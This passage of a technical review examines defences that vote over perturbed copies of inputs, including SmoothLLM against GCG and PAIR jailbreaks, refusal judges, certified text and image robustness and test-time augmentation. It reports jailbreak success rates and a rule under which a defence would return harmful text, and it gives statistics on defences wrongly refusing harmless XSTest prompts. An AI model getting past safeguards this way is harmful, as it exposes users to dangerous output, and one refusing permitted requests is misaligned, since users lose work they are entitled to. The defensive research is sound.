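| 30% | 30% | 15% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 99% |

If the judge looks for harmful content, it counts refusals as harmless, so the random draw can return one. If it looks for refusals instead, the majority outvotes a few of them. Word dropping also tolerates occasional refusals, but five out of 20 are enough to block the answer. With more copies, it would almost always refuse a query if the base model refused more than 20% of the copies on average, even if the model answered most of them.

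The list of refusal phrases also causes errors. For closed models, Robey and colleagues used a list that includes "creativity", "illegal" and "self-care", so an ordinary reply about creative writing can count as a refusal. This does little harm in SmoothLLM, which can still return the reply, but a check that blocks answers would refuse the user. At q = 20%, models sometimes replied that the prompt made no sense, and the judge counted this as an answer because it matched no phrase on the list. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) found that SmoothLLM performed better when Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, replaced the phrase list. This added about ten model runs per prompt.

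Ordinary test questions rarely provoke refusals, whereas XSTest contains harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters, using two defences that add protective text to the prompt and do not involve voting. With either defence, the refusal rate was below 1% on tests of science, mathematics and coding. On XSTest, the defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points, from 12% without a defence. Cao and colleagues probably also missed many wrongful refusals because they tested with search queries.

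With SmoothLLM, refusals appear to be a smaller problem than damaged answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues rate over-refusal as negligible for the group of defences that includes it, although their text also lists one member of that group, retokenization (splitting words into unusual pieces), among the methods with high refusal rates. When they gave the models plainly unsafe requests from XSTest, SmoothLLM reduced the share answered by at most four percentage points, so its random edits did not make the models much more likely to refuse.

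Word dropping may do far worse on newer models. *SoK* reports that a defence called "Robust Aligned", probably this method, refused every harmless XSTest prompt with both Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. A rate of exactly 100% could mean that the refusal check was badly matched to these models, rather than that dropping words removed the meaning of every prompt. Either way, a refusal check tuned on one model needs retesting on harmless prompts when the model changes.

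### Choosing the settings from attack data

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, offer a procedure for choosing SmoothLLM's settings. In their example, an organisation wants to stop a certain type of jailbreak at least 95% of the time. It measures how often these attacks succeed after a given number of character changes, and finds that six changes to the attacker's text bring the rate below 5%. It then calculates that 10 copies are enough for the vote when the prompt has 240 characters and the system changes 24 of them per copy (q = 10%).

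The calculation uses only data on attacks. A larger q makes it more likely that at least six changes fall on the attacker's text, assumed to be 100 characters long. The simpler formula gives a probability of about 97% with 24 swaps but only about 38% with 12. A tighter version also gives some weight to fewer than six changes, so it penalises a small q less. The procedure does not penalise a large q, even though q determines the damage to benign queries.

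The worked case swaps 10% of the prompt's characters, twice the rate that Robey and colleagues call manageable. With 24 swaps, a given 20-character string in the middle of the prompt stays intact in only about 11% of copies. Adding copies strengthens the guarantee against attacks, but the user still receives a response generated from only one of them.

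## Votes on the answer itself in language and vision-language models

Many prompts ask for a short answer, such as a sentiment label, a multiple-choice letter or a number. The system can then count votes for each answer, as with image labels. SmoothLLM votes only on whether replies are harmful, but voting on the answer can also correct mistakes.

To make the copies, the system masks, deletes or replaces words, or paraphrases the whole prompt. Changing one word can reverse a text's correct label, whereas noise on a photograph can hide the object but doesn't change what the object is.

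### When a copy has a different right answer

The review "The film is not worth seeing" is negative. Deleting "not" gives "The film is worth seeing", which is positive. A base model that correctly labels this copy positive therefore casts a wrong vote on the original.

Suppose the system deletes each word independently with probability m, and the base model answers "negative" exactly when "not" remains. The correct label's vote share is 1 − m, so it wins as long as m is below 50%. The mildly positive review "The food was not bad" is more fragile because it looks negative without "not", and probably also without "bad". If the base model answers correctly only when both words remain, the correct label's share is (1 − m)², and it loses the vote once m exceeds about 29%. Longer reviews tolerate more deletion because they usually repeat their verdict in other words, which is why some systems delete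 more from longer texts.

A better base model doesn't solve this problem, since even a perfect reader would label each copy by its own meaning. Training on the copies with the original labels helps a lot with image noise, but here it would teach the model to sometimes label "The film is worth seeing" as a negative review.

In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy on clean inputs Alpaca, an open language model, loses with such votes. They tested it on SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and AG News, which contains news items sorted by topic.

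| Method | SST-2 clean accuracy | AG News clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no vote | 89% | 85% |
| Vote over synonym replacements | 85% | 83% |
| Vote over masked copies | 84% | 82% |
| Vote over masked copies, with self-denoising | 90% | 84% |

Masking lowered accuracy by five points on film reviews and three on news. Every accuracy in the experiment is a multiple of half a point, which suggests about 200 test texts, so one point is probably only two texts. A smaller loss on news would still make sense, because many words in an article indicate its topic, while a one-sentence review may depend on a single word.

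### Letting the model fill in the blanks

The last row uses *self-denoising*, which applies the idea of an image denoiser to text without training a second network:

1. The system masks random words in the input.
2. The base model fills in the blanks, with instructions to write a fluent sentence and preserve the meaning.
3. The same model classifies the completed sentence, and its label counts as one vote.

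*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023), which introduced the method, explains that language models have not learned to do these tasks on masked text. A sentence with the masks filled in looks more like ordinary input. If most of the words are masked, however, the model may write a sentence with a different meaning, so Ji and colleagues switch to deleting the masks at a mask rate of 60%.

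With self-denoising, the vote's clean accuracy was within a point of the base model's on both tasks. Filling in blanks cannot recover a lost "not", because the missing word in "The film is ___ worth seeing" could just as well be "definitely". Most of the accuracy lost to masking in this test therefore probably came from the unfamiliar appearance of masked text, which self-denoising can repair. Self-denoising adds a second model run for each copy that is filled in.

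Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, avoid these extra runs by taking replacement words from a dictionary. Their example of what can go wrong is a sentence that calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful". With "polite" in its place, a model may no longer read the sentence as praise. CluCERT tries to remove such copies before the vote:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the system keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
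2. The system masks random words and replaces them with synonyms or with words that have similar *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning.
3. It computes an embedding of each whole copy, filters out copies that seem too far from the original meaning, and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The base model labels the remaining copies, and the majority wins.

The comparison used the open model Vicuna and 2,000 texts per data set. The two older methods also received the shortened inputs from step 1.

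| Method | SST-2 clean accuracy | AG News clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over masked copies | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| Self-denoising | 90.4% | 84.1% |
| CluCERT | 91.0% | 84.3% |
| CluCERT without step 1 | 91.0% | 85.0% |

CluCERT was clearly more accurate than plain masking on film reviews, by almost seven points. Its lead over self-denoising was at most 0.6 points, which could be chance, but it made its copies about 6.8 times as fast. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy for Vicuna without a vote, so we can compare the methods with each other but can't tell how much accuracy any of them loses.

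The filter compares meanings only roughly, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings. A copy whose meaning has been reversed may therefore pass the filter. The proof that clustering enlarges the certified radius assumes that clustering raises the leading label's vote share, whether or not that label is correct.

### A shift that every copy shares

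Edits that preserve the meaning can still push a model's outputs in a consistent direction. In May 2026, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, tested random typing errors, invisible characters, added markup and changes to a prompt's layout. Let M(x) be one of the model's internal outputs on prompt x, such as the logit for "yes", and let δ be a random edit. They define the *perturbation-induced bias* as

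bias = E[M(x + δ)] − M(x),

the average output on edited prompts minus the output on the original. They found that it was not zero for a large proportion of the outputs they examined.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when a certain score is positive, and the original prompt scores 1.0. Edits to the prompt lower the score by 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The edited copies then have an average score of −0.5. If their scores are normally distributed, "yes" gets 31% of the votes, and "no" wins almost every vote over 101 copies. Averaging the scores of more copies removes the random variation, but the average approaches −0.5, not the original 1.0.

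A bound in the paper separates the two effects. For m prompts, the probability is at least 1 − φ that an edit changes the output on none of them by more than

C + √(Vm/φ),

where C is the largest bias, ignoring its sign, and V is the largest variance. Averaging n independent copies divides V by n but leaves C as it was.

The proposed correction subtracts the estimated bias from the output. In the example, this would return the average score to 1.0 and raise the vote share of "yes" to 84%. The simplest version subtracts the same constant for every prompt. On one randomly chosen task, with three models and two kinds of edit, the search found a suitable constant in only two of the six cases. A more flexible version predicts the bias from the model's internal features, with a linear formula fitted to pairs of original and edited prompts. It requires access to the model's internals but no correct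 labels.

The table gives averages for the flexible version. The loss and the change on clean prompts are percentages of the model's original accuracy on clean prompts, not percentage points.

| Edits | Model | Accuracy lost to edits | Share of the loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Llama | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Layout | Olmo | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Layout | Qwen | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
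| Text | Llama | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Text | Olmo | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Text | Qwen | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

The losses are high partly because Zhou and colleagues selected tasks on which edits hurt performance. Recovery also varied widely between tasks, most of all for Llama with layout changes, where the standard deviation was 97 percentage points. The last column shows how much the correction hurt performance on unedited prompts, which have no such shift to remove.

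A voting system could avoid that harm by correcting only the perturbed copies, but the experiments didn't include a vote. The paper equates a smoothed model's accuracy with the base model's average accuracy on perturbed inputs. These results measure that average, which is the accuracy of an answer from a single copy, not of a vote. The correction should also help a vote on inputs where the bias had caused wrong answers on most copies.

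The correction can also work on longer answers if it acts inside the network. On GSM8K, the arithmetic test on which SmoothLLM lost so much accuracy, text edits lowered Qwen's score by 34.3 points. Correcting an early layer recovered 69% of this loss, or about 24 points, but correcting a late layer increased the loss by about 80%.

### A picture and its text together

Vision-language models take a picture and a text, and a system can perturb either or both. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, perturbed both inputs to a model that labels pairs of pictures and captions as safe or unsafe. They used memes whose picture and caption are each harmless alone but offensive together. The system added Gaussian noise to the picture, ran a denoiser on it, and replaced random tokens of the caption with other tokens.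 The table gives the smoothed model's accuracy for different shares of replaced tokens.

| Image noise, σ | No tokens replaced | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75.7% | 32.4% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 91.9% | 74.8% | 33.8% | 2.9% |
| 1.0 | 88.6% | 68.1% | 32.9% | 2.4% |

Replacing a quarter of the caption's tokens lowered accuracy far more than adding heavy noise to the picture. In one meme, the caption reads "Look how many people love you", and changing "love" to "hate" is enough to change the label. When the system replaced tokens at the same rate but only in an added suffix, accuracy was still about 95%.

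Accuracy starts at 100% because Delattre and colleagues kept only the test pairs that the base model labelled unsafe. The vote had no mistakes to correct, so the table shows only how often it made a correct answer wrong. The table also contains no safe pairs. Garbling a caption is unlikely to make the model answer "unsafe", so a test set that included safe pairs would probably show a smaller loss.

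Removing parts of the input was even worse. When the system kept only a random half of the tokens and half of the image patches, the average share of votes for "unsafe" fell from 100% to 12%. The correct label depends on a combination of details, just as the meaning of "not bad" depends on both words, so a copy that loses one of those details no longer supports the label.

### Answers that rarely match word for word

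A description of a picture is free text, so exact matches are rare. Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SmoothGuard*, count similar answers together instead:

1. The system makes nine copies of the picture with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 and adds the original as a tenth. It leaves the text unchanged, because altering it had severely reduced performance.
2. The vision-language model answers the prompt for each picture.
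3. A second model computes an embedding of each answer.
4. A clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the answers into two groups.
5. The system returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger group.

The algorithm splits the answers into two groups even if they naturally form one or three. If all ten answers agree, this does little harm, because either group contains a good answer. But suppose four answers are right, three contain one mistake and three contain another. If the two wrong sets resemble each other more than they resemble the right answers, they form a group of six and win, although the right answer was the most common. The algorithm can also group "There is a dog" with "There is no dog", because their embeddings can be close.

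Su and colleagues tested clean inputs with POPE, which asks whether particular objects appear in a picture. Qwen2.5-VL improved on all three parts of the test, while LLaVA-1.5 declined slightly. Su and colleagues chart these results only as percentages of each model's original score, so the change in points is unclear. Both models' scores hardly changed on open questions about pictures, where another language model graded the answers.

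The noise range was chosen by running Qwen on part of POPE, where its accuracy peaked between σ = 0.1 and 0.2 and declined beyond 0.3. This choice favours Qwen on that test. Some of Qwen's gain might also come from running the model ten times, which could help even without noise.

Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, avoid matching finished answers. Their system alters both the picture and the text, and combines the copies while the model is still writing. For each candidate token v, it averages the probabilities that the model gives on the N copies,

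p̄(v) = (p₁(v) + … + p_N(v)) / N,

and adds the token with the highest average to the answer. All the copies continue from the same words, so the system produces a single answer and has nothing to cluster. This amounts to a soft vote on every token, and it works only when the system can read the model's token probabilities.

### Comparing with repeated runs of the same prompt

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) uses this variation by having the model work through the same prompt several times and taking the most frequent final answer.

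A gain from voting over perturbed copies may come from the voting alone. In the earlier two-label calculation, a vote over 11 copies raised accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a vote over 11 runs of an unaltered prompt can do the same. If a vote over 11 paraphrases also reached 75%, the paraphrasing would have added nothing. A vote over damaged copies can also match the accuracy of one run and still be less accurate than a vote over the same number of undamaged runs. A fair test compares one run, a vote over n runs of the original prompt, and a vote over n runs of altered prompts.

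*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared repeated sampling with seven more elaborate methods for improving reasoning, such as having a model criticise its own work, and none did better with the same amount of compute. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) made the comparison for perturbed prompts, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on 400 questions from each of six benchmarks.

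| Vote over | Average gain over one run | 95% interval | Questions on which answers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | +0.9 points | 0.0 to 1.8 | 22.8% |
| Copies with typing errors | +1.2 points | 0.3 to 2.2 | 37.8% |
| Paraphrases | +1.8 points | 0.9 to 2.7 | 27.4% |

Repeated runs of the unchanged prompt therefore gave about half of the gain from paraphrases. The remaining advantage of paraphrases over repeated runs was statistically significant, but the advantage of typing errors was not. The methods didn't use exactly the same number of calls, because Kozodoi and colleagues chose whichever of 2, 4 or 6 copies worked best for each method and benchmark. Paraphrasing used fewer copies on average than the other two methods, plus one call to write the paraphrases.

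Typing errors caused the most disagreement among answers but not the largest gain in accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, typing errors made the answers differ on 38% of questions, compared with 7% for repeated runs, probably because some of the errors changed the problem itself.

Paraphrases can help by making a vague question explicit. One economics question consists of the words "Tariffs and quotas" and four possible endings. The model chose a wrong ending for the original question but the right one for two of four paraphrases, which asked directly about domestic sales. The paper reports that the right answer won by three votes to two, but the individual answers it describes, counting the original, give three votes to the wrong ending. The example therefore shows that wording can change the model's answer, but not that voting corrected it.

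The gains shrank on stronger models. These are accuracies on MMMLU, a multiple-choice test in 14 languages:

| Method | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 79.75% | 85.50% | 88.25% |
| Repeated runs | 81.00% | 86.75% | 88.25% |
| Typing errors | 81.25% | 86.75% | 87.00% |
| Paraphrases | 82.50% | 87.50% | 88.50% |

For Opus, voting over paraphrased copies gained one correct answer out of 400 questions, and voting over copies with typing errors lost five. Both differences are tiny. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than all three models tested, so they probably have even less to gain on a test like this.

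### Many runs of one wording, or a few runs of many

An older experiment fixed the total exactly. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase and Solve*, always sampled 40 answers to a mathematics problem and divided them equally among one or more paraphrases. On 300 GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 had these accuracies:

| Where the 40 answers came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original wording | 76.3% |
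| 1 paraphrase | 72.2% |
| 2 paraphrases | 76.0% |
| 4 paraphrases | 77.7% |
| 8 paraphrases | 79.3% |

A single paraphrase did worse than the original wording. Effects varied widely, with 12% of paraphrases raising the share of correct answers to a problem by more than 25 percentage points and 13% lowering it by more than 25. With forty answers to one wording, the winning answer for that wording is nearly settled, so further runs would add little. Spreading the answers over eight wordings reduces the risk that one unlucky phrasing decides the result.

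Zhou and colleagues also report accuracy separately for "hard" problems, the 31% on which at most half of the original answers were right. With eight paraphrases, gains on hard problems raised overall accuracy by about 4.7 points, while losses on the other problems lowered it by about 1.7. With one paraphrase, the gain was 1.0 points and the loss was 5.1. Some of these gains and losses would probably also appear with 40 fresh answers to the original wording, since some problems fall on one side of the 50% line by chance.

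Current models show the same mixture of corrections and corruptions. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a statement. They varied the request by showing other statements alongside the target or by asking for more answers at once. One such change altered nine of 90 answers from the small model Qwen-3.5-4B. Four were corrections, four were corruptions and one was a switch between wrong answers, so accuracy stayed at 68 out of 90. The nine changes involved six statements, and the answers to all six also varied when the same request was repeated.

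They then compared twelve identical requests with twelve varied ones on 30 statements. With varied requests, average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 85.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, fell from 81.7% to 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and stayed at 83.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Voting over three answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.4 points with identical requests and by +0.2 to +1.1 with varied ones. With so few statements, these differences are too small to establish an advantage. Voting also could not correct many of the errors. On statements from 93 other contracts, Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all twelve times in 76 cases, and six of those answers were wrong.

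### The same control with pictures

Kaya and colleagues compared the methods on a small vision-language model, using eight copies or runs for each vote. Four benchmarks make the overall averages hard to interpret, so the last column leaves them out. On one, which asks questions about diagrams, accuracy fell from 68.5% to below 4% with both kinds of vote, probably because of a failure to extract or match the answers. On two others, the single answer scored zero, perhaps because of its format. The fourth is a captioning test with a different kind of score.

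| Method | Average of all nine | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.8 | 63.4 |
| Vote over repeated runs | 36.4 | 63.2 |
| Vote over altered inputs | 40.9 | 64.7 |
| Token averaging over altered inputs | 47.9 | 65.7 |

On the five remaining benchmarks, voting over repeated runs brought no gain, while voting over altered inputs gained one to two points. Some of the advantage of altered inputs may come from how the model picked tokens, since it sampled them randomly in the repeated runs but always took the most probable token for altered inputs.

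Altering more parts of the input can lower accuracy. On MMMU, a test that combines pictures with questions, Kozodoi and colleagues got 66.1% from one run of Haiku 4.5 and 67.1% from repeated runs. Paraphrasing the question gave 68.1%, and slightly rotating the picture and changing its brightness and contrast gave 67.6%. Altering both the question and the picture gave 65.1%, one point below a single run and two points below repeated runs, which are the fairer comparison.

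### Predicting the gain from two runs

A developer can estimate whether a vote is worth the extra runs without running it in full. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that for questions with two possible answers, two independent runs per question on a labelled test set are enough to bound the accuracy of a vote of any size. The first run estimates the average chance of a right answer, and adding the second shows how much that chance varies between questions.

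The earlier test set shows why this works. The right label had a share of 0.9 on half of the inputs and 0.4 on the other half, so both runs would be right on about 49% of the inputs. If every input had the same 65% chance of a right answer, both runs would be right on about 42%. The calculation should also work for perturbed prompts if the system draws the two copies independently.

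## Rules that keep the original answer

A vote can make a correct answer wrong only if the system lets the vote replace it. Some designs therefore use perturbed copies mainly as a check and leave the base model's answer unchanged on most clean inputs. This protects clean accuracy, but attackers know how to change the base model's answer.

### Answering the unaltered prompt

SmoothLLM answers only edited copies of a prompt, but Robey and colleagues also tried a variant that usually answers the original:

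1. The system makes N edited copies and runs the base model on each. As before, a judge marks objectionable responses 1.
2. If the share of 1s exceeds (N − 1)/N, the system flags the prompt.
3. Otherwise, it returns the base model's response to the unaltered prompt.

The share can exceed (N − 1)/N only if every response gets a 1. With 10 copies, nine marks are not enough.

On the instruction-following test, this variant matched the undefended model at every value of q, the percentage of characters changed. This is expected, because if the vote never flags a benign prompt, users get the same responses as without the defence, however badly the edits damage the copies. The variant needs one more model run than basic SmoothLLM.

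### Why the result depends on the judge

If the judge only checks for refusal phrases and marks any response without one as 1, it gives a 1 to all ten helpful responses to a benign query, and the system flags the query. Under SmoothLLM's usual rule for flagged prompts, the system would then return one of those responses, so the user would again get an answer to a perturbed copy.

With this judge, the user gets an answer to the original prompt only if at least one of the ten copies produces a refusal phrase. If each copy does so independently with probability r, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰, which is 10% for r = 1%, 40% for r = 5% and 89% for r = 20%. More refusals on the copies would therefore improve the answers to benign queries. A system that refused all flagged prompts would refuse most ordinary questions.

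A judge that detects harmful content has the opposite effect. Even if it wrongly flagged half of the responses to benign queries, it would flag all ten responses for only about one query in 1,000 if its errors were independent. They may not be, since a judge that wrongly flags one answer about the history of poison gas may wrongly flag all ten. Still, the defended model matched the undefended one at every q, which suggests that the judge in this test based its decisions on content.

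### Attack results that don't fit the rule

Robey and colleagues report that, with 10 copies and q = 5%, the variant stops about as many attacks as basic SmoothLLM. GCG is an attack that adds a string of specially chosen characters to a harmful request, and PAIR rewords the request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
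|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Basic SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |
| PAIR | Variant | 43 | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| GCG | None | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG | Basic SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| GCG | Variant | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the rule as written. If a jailbreak works on the original prompt but fails on eight of ten edited copies, basic SmoothLLM returns one of the eight refusals. The variant instead answers the original prompt, because the marks are not all 1, and returns the harmful text. If all ten copies produce harmful text, the usual rule for flagged prompts returns one of those responses.

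The paper doesn't explain this, but the table may count how often the vote flagged a prompt, with no check of the text a user would receive. Getting ten marks out of ten is harder than getting a majority, which would fit the slightly lower PAIR figures for Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The result for benign prompts is credible, but the protection is unproven until someone checks the returned responses.

A safer rule would also check the response to the original prompt before returning it. The word-dropping check described earlier avoids the problem by blocking the original answer after just a few refusals on the copies.

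### What a guarantee for the vote covers

The same gap can appear in any system that votes on copies and then answers the original. Suppose an attacker submits an input x′ within the smoothed model g's certified radius around a clean input x. The base model f has no certificate and may answer x′ wrongly. Three possible rules give very different protection:

| Rule | Result on clean inputs | What the certificate covers |
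|---|---|---|
| Use the vote to accept or flag the input, and return f's answer if accepted | f's answer, unless flagged | Only the decision to accept or flag |
| Return f's answer if g agrees, otherwise abstain | The shared answer or none | The system never returns an answer other than g(x), but an attacker can make it abstain |
| Return f's answer if g agrees, otherwise return g's | Always g's answer | The final answer |

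Under the rule in the top row, a certificate can help the attacker, because a vote that provably accepts every input near x also accepts the altered ones that f gets wrong. The rule in the bottom row has a full guarantee, but it always outputs g's answer, so its clean accuracy is no higher than g's. On the ten invented photographs at the start, the rule with abstention would give four right answers and one wrong one, and abstain on the other five.

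The proof for basic SmoothLLM covers its final response because the method returns one of the responses it judged. The proof uses a threshold of one half and assumes that an attack string fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. This assumption also implies that an unaltered attack always succeeds, so answering the original prompt is unsafe if it contains an attack.

### Acting only when the copies disagree

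Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, show that a rule can preserve most clean answers and still have a guarantee for the final one. Their defence is for adversarial patches, small regions of a picture in which an attacker can change every pixel at will, for example with a printed sticker. The perturbed copies are pictures with one part masked. In the standard version, the system does the following:

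1. It places a mask at each of 36 overlapping positions in turn and classifies each masked picture.
2. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
3. If they disagree, it examines each mask that led to a minority label. It keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks on top, and classifies the results. If they all agree, it returns the minority label.
4. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the most common label from step 1.

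On a picture 224 pixels wide, a defence against patches 32 pixels wide uses masks 64 pixels wide. Each mask hides about 8% of the picture, and wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers all of it.

The system never classifies the unaltered picture. But a clean picture of a dog usually still shows a dog when any 8% of the picture is hidden, so the 36 labels agree and normally match the base model's answer. The table gives results for patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture or 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 picture.

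| Data and model | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, PatchCleanser | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet | 82.3% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 98.3% | 97.8% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

The defence lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in every row. The best earlier certified defence in the ImageNet comparison was limited to about 55% clean accuracy, mainly because such defences required networks that process only small parts of a picture at a time.

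As with noise, the base model needs suitable training. Xiang and colleagues trained their networks on pictures with random squares blanked out. Without this training, the defended ResNet had a clean accuracy of 94.3% on CIFAR-10 but a certified accuracy of only 39.4%. The ViT hardly needed it on ImageNet, where its clean accuracy was 83.6%.

A minority label can overturn the majority only if every mask in a full set of second masks gives that label, which also protects clean accuracy. A faster version drops this requirement and compares pairs of masks that give different labels. It has the same certified accuracy but lower clean accuracy, because it chooses a wrong minority label more often on clean images.

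The standard version takes 36 model runs when the labels agree, and each minority mask can add as many as 36 more. With the ViT on ImageNet, the average time per picture rose from 0.017 seconds to 0.67. Using only four masks cut this to 0.08 seconds and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point, from 83.8% to 82.7%. Certified accuracy fell much more, from 62.2% to 44.3%, because with fewer masks, each has to be larger to leave no gaps.

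### Why the final label is safe

The proof assumes that the masks can cover every allowed patch and that the base model labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch:

- *The wrong label can't win in step 2.* One mask hides the whole patch, and the model labels that copy correctly, so the 36 labels can't all be wrong.
- *A wrong minority label can't pass step 3.* One of the added masks hides the patch and brings back the right label, which breaks the agreement.
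- *A right minority label does pass.* Once a mask has hidden the patch, any further mask only hides more of the clean picture, and the model still labels it correctly.

The system therefore gives the right final label for any patch within the limits, without abstaining. It also has no sampling error, because it tries every mask instead of drawing copies at random.

The guarantee holds only if the patch is no larger than the assumed limit. It doesn't cover small changes spread over the whole picture. Checking the condition requires the correct label, so developers can measure certified accuracy on a test set but can't certify a new, unlabelled picture.

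Preparing for larger patches reduces certified accuracy more than clean accuracy. For a patch covering a quarter of an ImageNet picture, clean accuracy was above 80%, while certified accuracy was 20.5%. A clean picture gets a unanimous label if the prediction stays the same under each mask applied on its own, but the certificate requires a correct prediction under every pair of masks. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) therefore aims to improve accuracy on doubly masked pictures.

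Xiang and colleagues also compared PatchCleanser with Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence that only detects patches. Detection is easier to certify, and Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of pictures. But at a clean accuracy of about 84%, both methods certified about 60%. An attacker can make Minority Reports abstain, whereas PatchCleanser still returns the right label on the pictures it certifies.

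### One vote among 50, or a fixed weight

Another way to keep the original answer is to include it in the vote. This hardly helps if it counts the same as each noisy copy's answer, because one extra vote can only create or break a tie. Suppose the base model labels a photograph "cat", while 15 of 49 noisy copies get "cat" and 34 get "dog". Adding the original makes it 16 to 34, and "dog" still wins. The original was diluted in the same way when Medeiros added it to the average in his medical-image tests.

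If the original answer has a fixed weight of 0.4 and the copies' vote shares have a total weight of 0.6, the score for "cat" is 0.4 + 0.6 × 15/49 ≈ 0.58, so "cat" wins. It would win with votes from as few as 9 of the 49 copies, and drawing more copies would not reduce the original's weight.

This weight also helps an attacker who can change the base model's answer. If the base model labels an altered picture of a cat "dog", that label starts with 0.4 of the vote, so "cat" needs 41 of the 49 copies to win instead of 25. At a weight above 0.5, the original answer would always win.

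### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, study a more general form of this fixed weight. They combine an accurate model with a robust one, which can be a smoothed model or an adversarially trained network. The score for class i is

(1 − α) · gᵢ(x) + α · hᵢ(x),

where gᵢ is the accurate model's probability for the class, hᵢ is the robust model's, and α is the robust model's weight. The class with the highest score wins. (Here g is the accurate model, not the smoothed one.)

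The mixture works best if the robust model is much more confident in its correct predictions than in its wrong ones. Bai and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained network that had 83.5% clean accuracy. On clean images, the gap between its top two probabilities averaged 0.85 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Under one type of attack, the average gap was still 0.77 on the images it got right.

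With α = 0.6, the accurate model can correct many of the robust model's mistakes on clean images. Suppose the accurate model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the robust model gives it 0.35. The combined score for "cat" is about 0.61, so "cat" wins. Now suppose an attack lowers the accurate model's probability for "cat" to 0.01, but the robust model still gives it 0.93. The score is about 0.56, so "cat" still wins.

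Bai and colleagues prove that a fixed mixture returns the robust model's top class, whatever the accurate model outputs, if α is at least one half and that class leads every other class by at least (1 − α)/α throughout the certified region. The required lead is 0.67 at α = 0.6 and only 0.25 at α = 0.8, but at the higher α the accurate model is less able to correct the robust model's mistakes.

The guarantee applies only to the robust model's answer, and only when that answer has the required lead. The accurate model can change the answer only when that lead is missing, so the mixture never certifies the clean images it corrects.

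### How much radius the mixture gives up

If the robust part is a Gaussian vote over two classes, the leading class needs a share of at least 1/(2α) to withstand any answer from the accurate model. Combining this with Cohen and colleagues' bound gives a radius of

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2α))),

where p is the leading class's vote share. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and α = 0.6, the radius is about 0.68, compared with 1.16 for the vote alone.

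Bai and colleagues use a more cautious formula, which gives only 0.12 in this example. On CIFAR-10, they compared a mixture with an ordinary smoothed model that used less noise and had the same clean accuracy. The ordinary model certified more images under their tightest formulas. They suggest that smoothed models often choose the right answer with a lead too small for the mixture to use. That may be true, but the cautious formula also understates the mixture's radius, so a better formula could change the comparison.

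The mixture adds only one model run to the thousands in the vote.

### Choosing the weight for each image

A fixed α mixes the two models in the same proportion for clean and attacked images. In adaptive smoothing, Bai and colleagues train a third network to choose α for each image from the internal features of the other two. They prove that some choice of weights would make the mixture right whenever either model is right, but the proof uses the correct label to choose those weights. A real network doesn't have the label, so it has to predict which model is right.

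*MixedNUTS* (2024) needs no such network. It applies a nonlinear transformation to the logits to improve the models' confidence before mixing, and finds the transformation's settings by grid search. The transformation hardly changes the accuracy of either model on its own.

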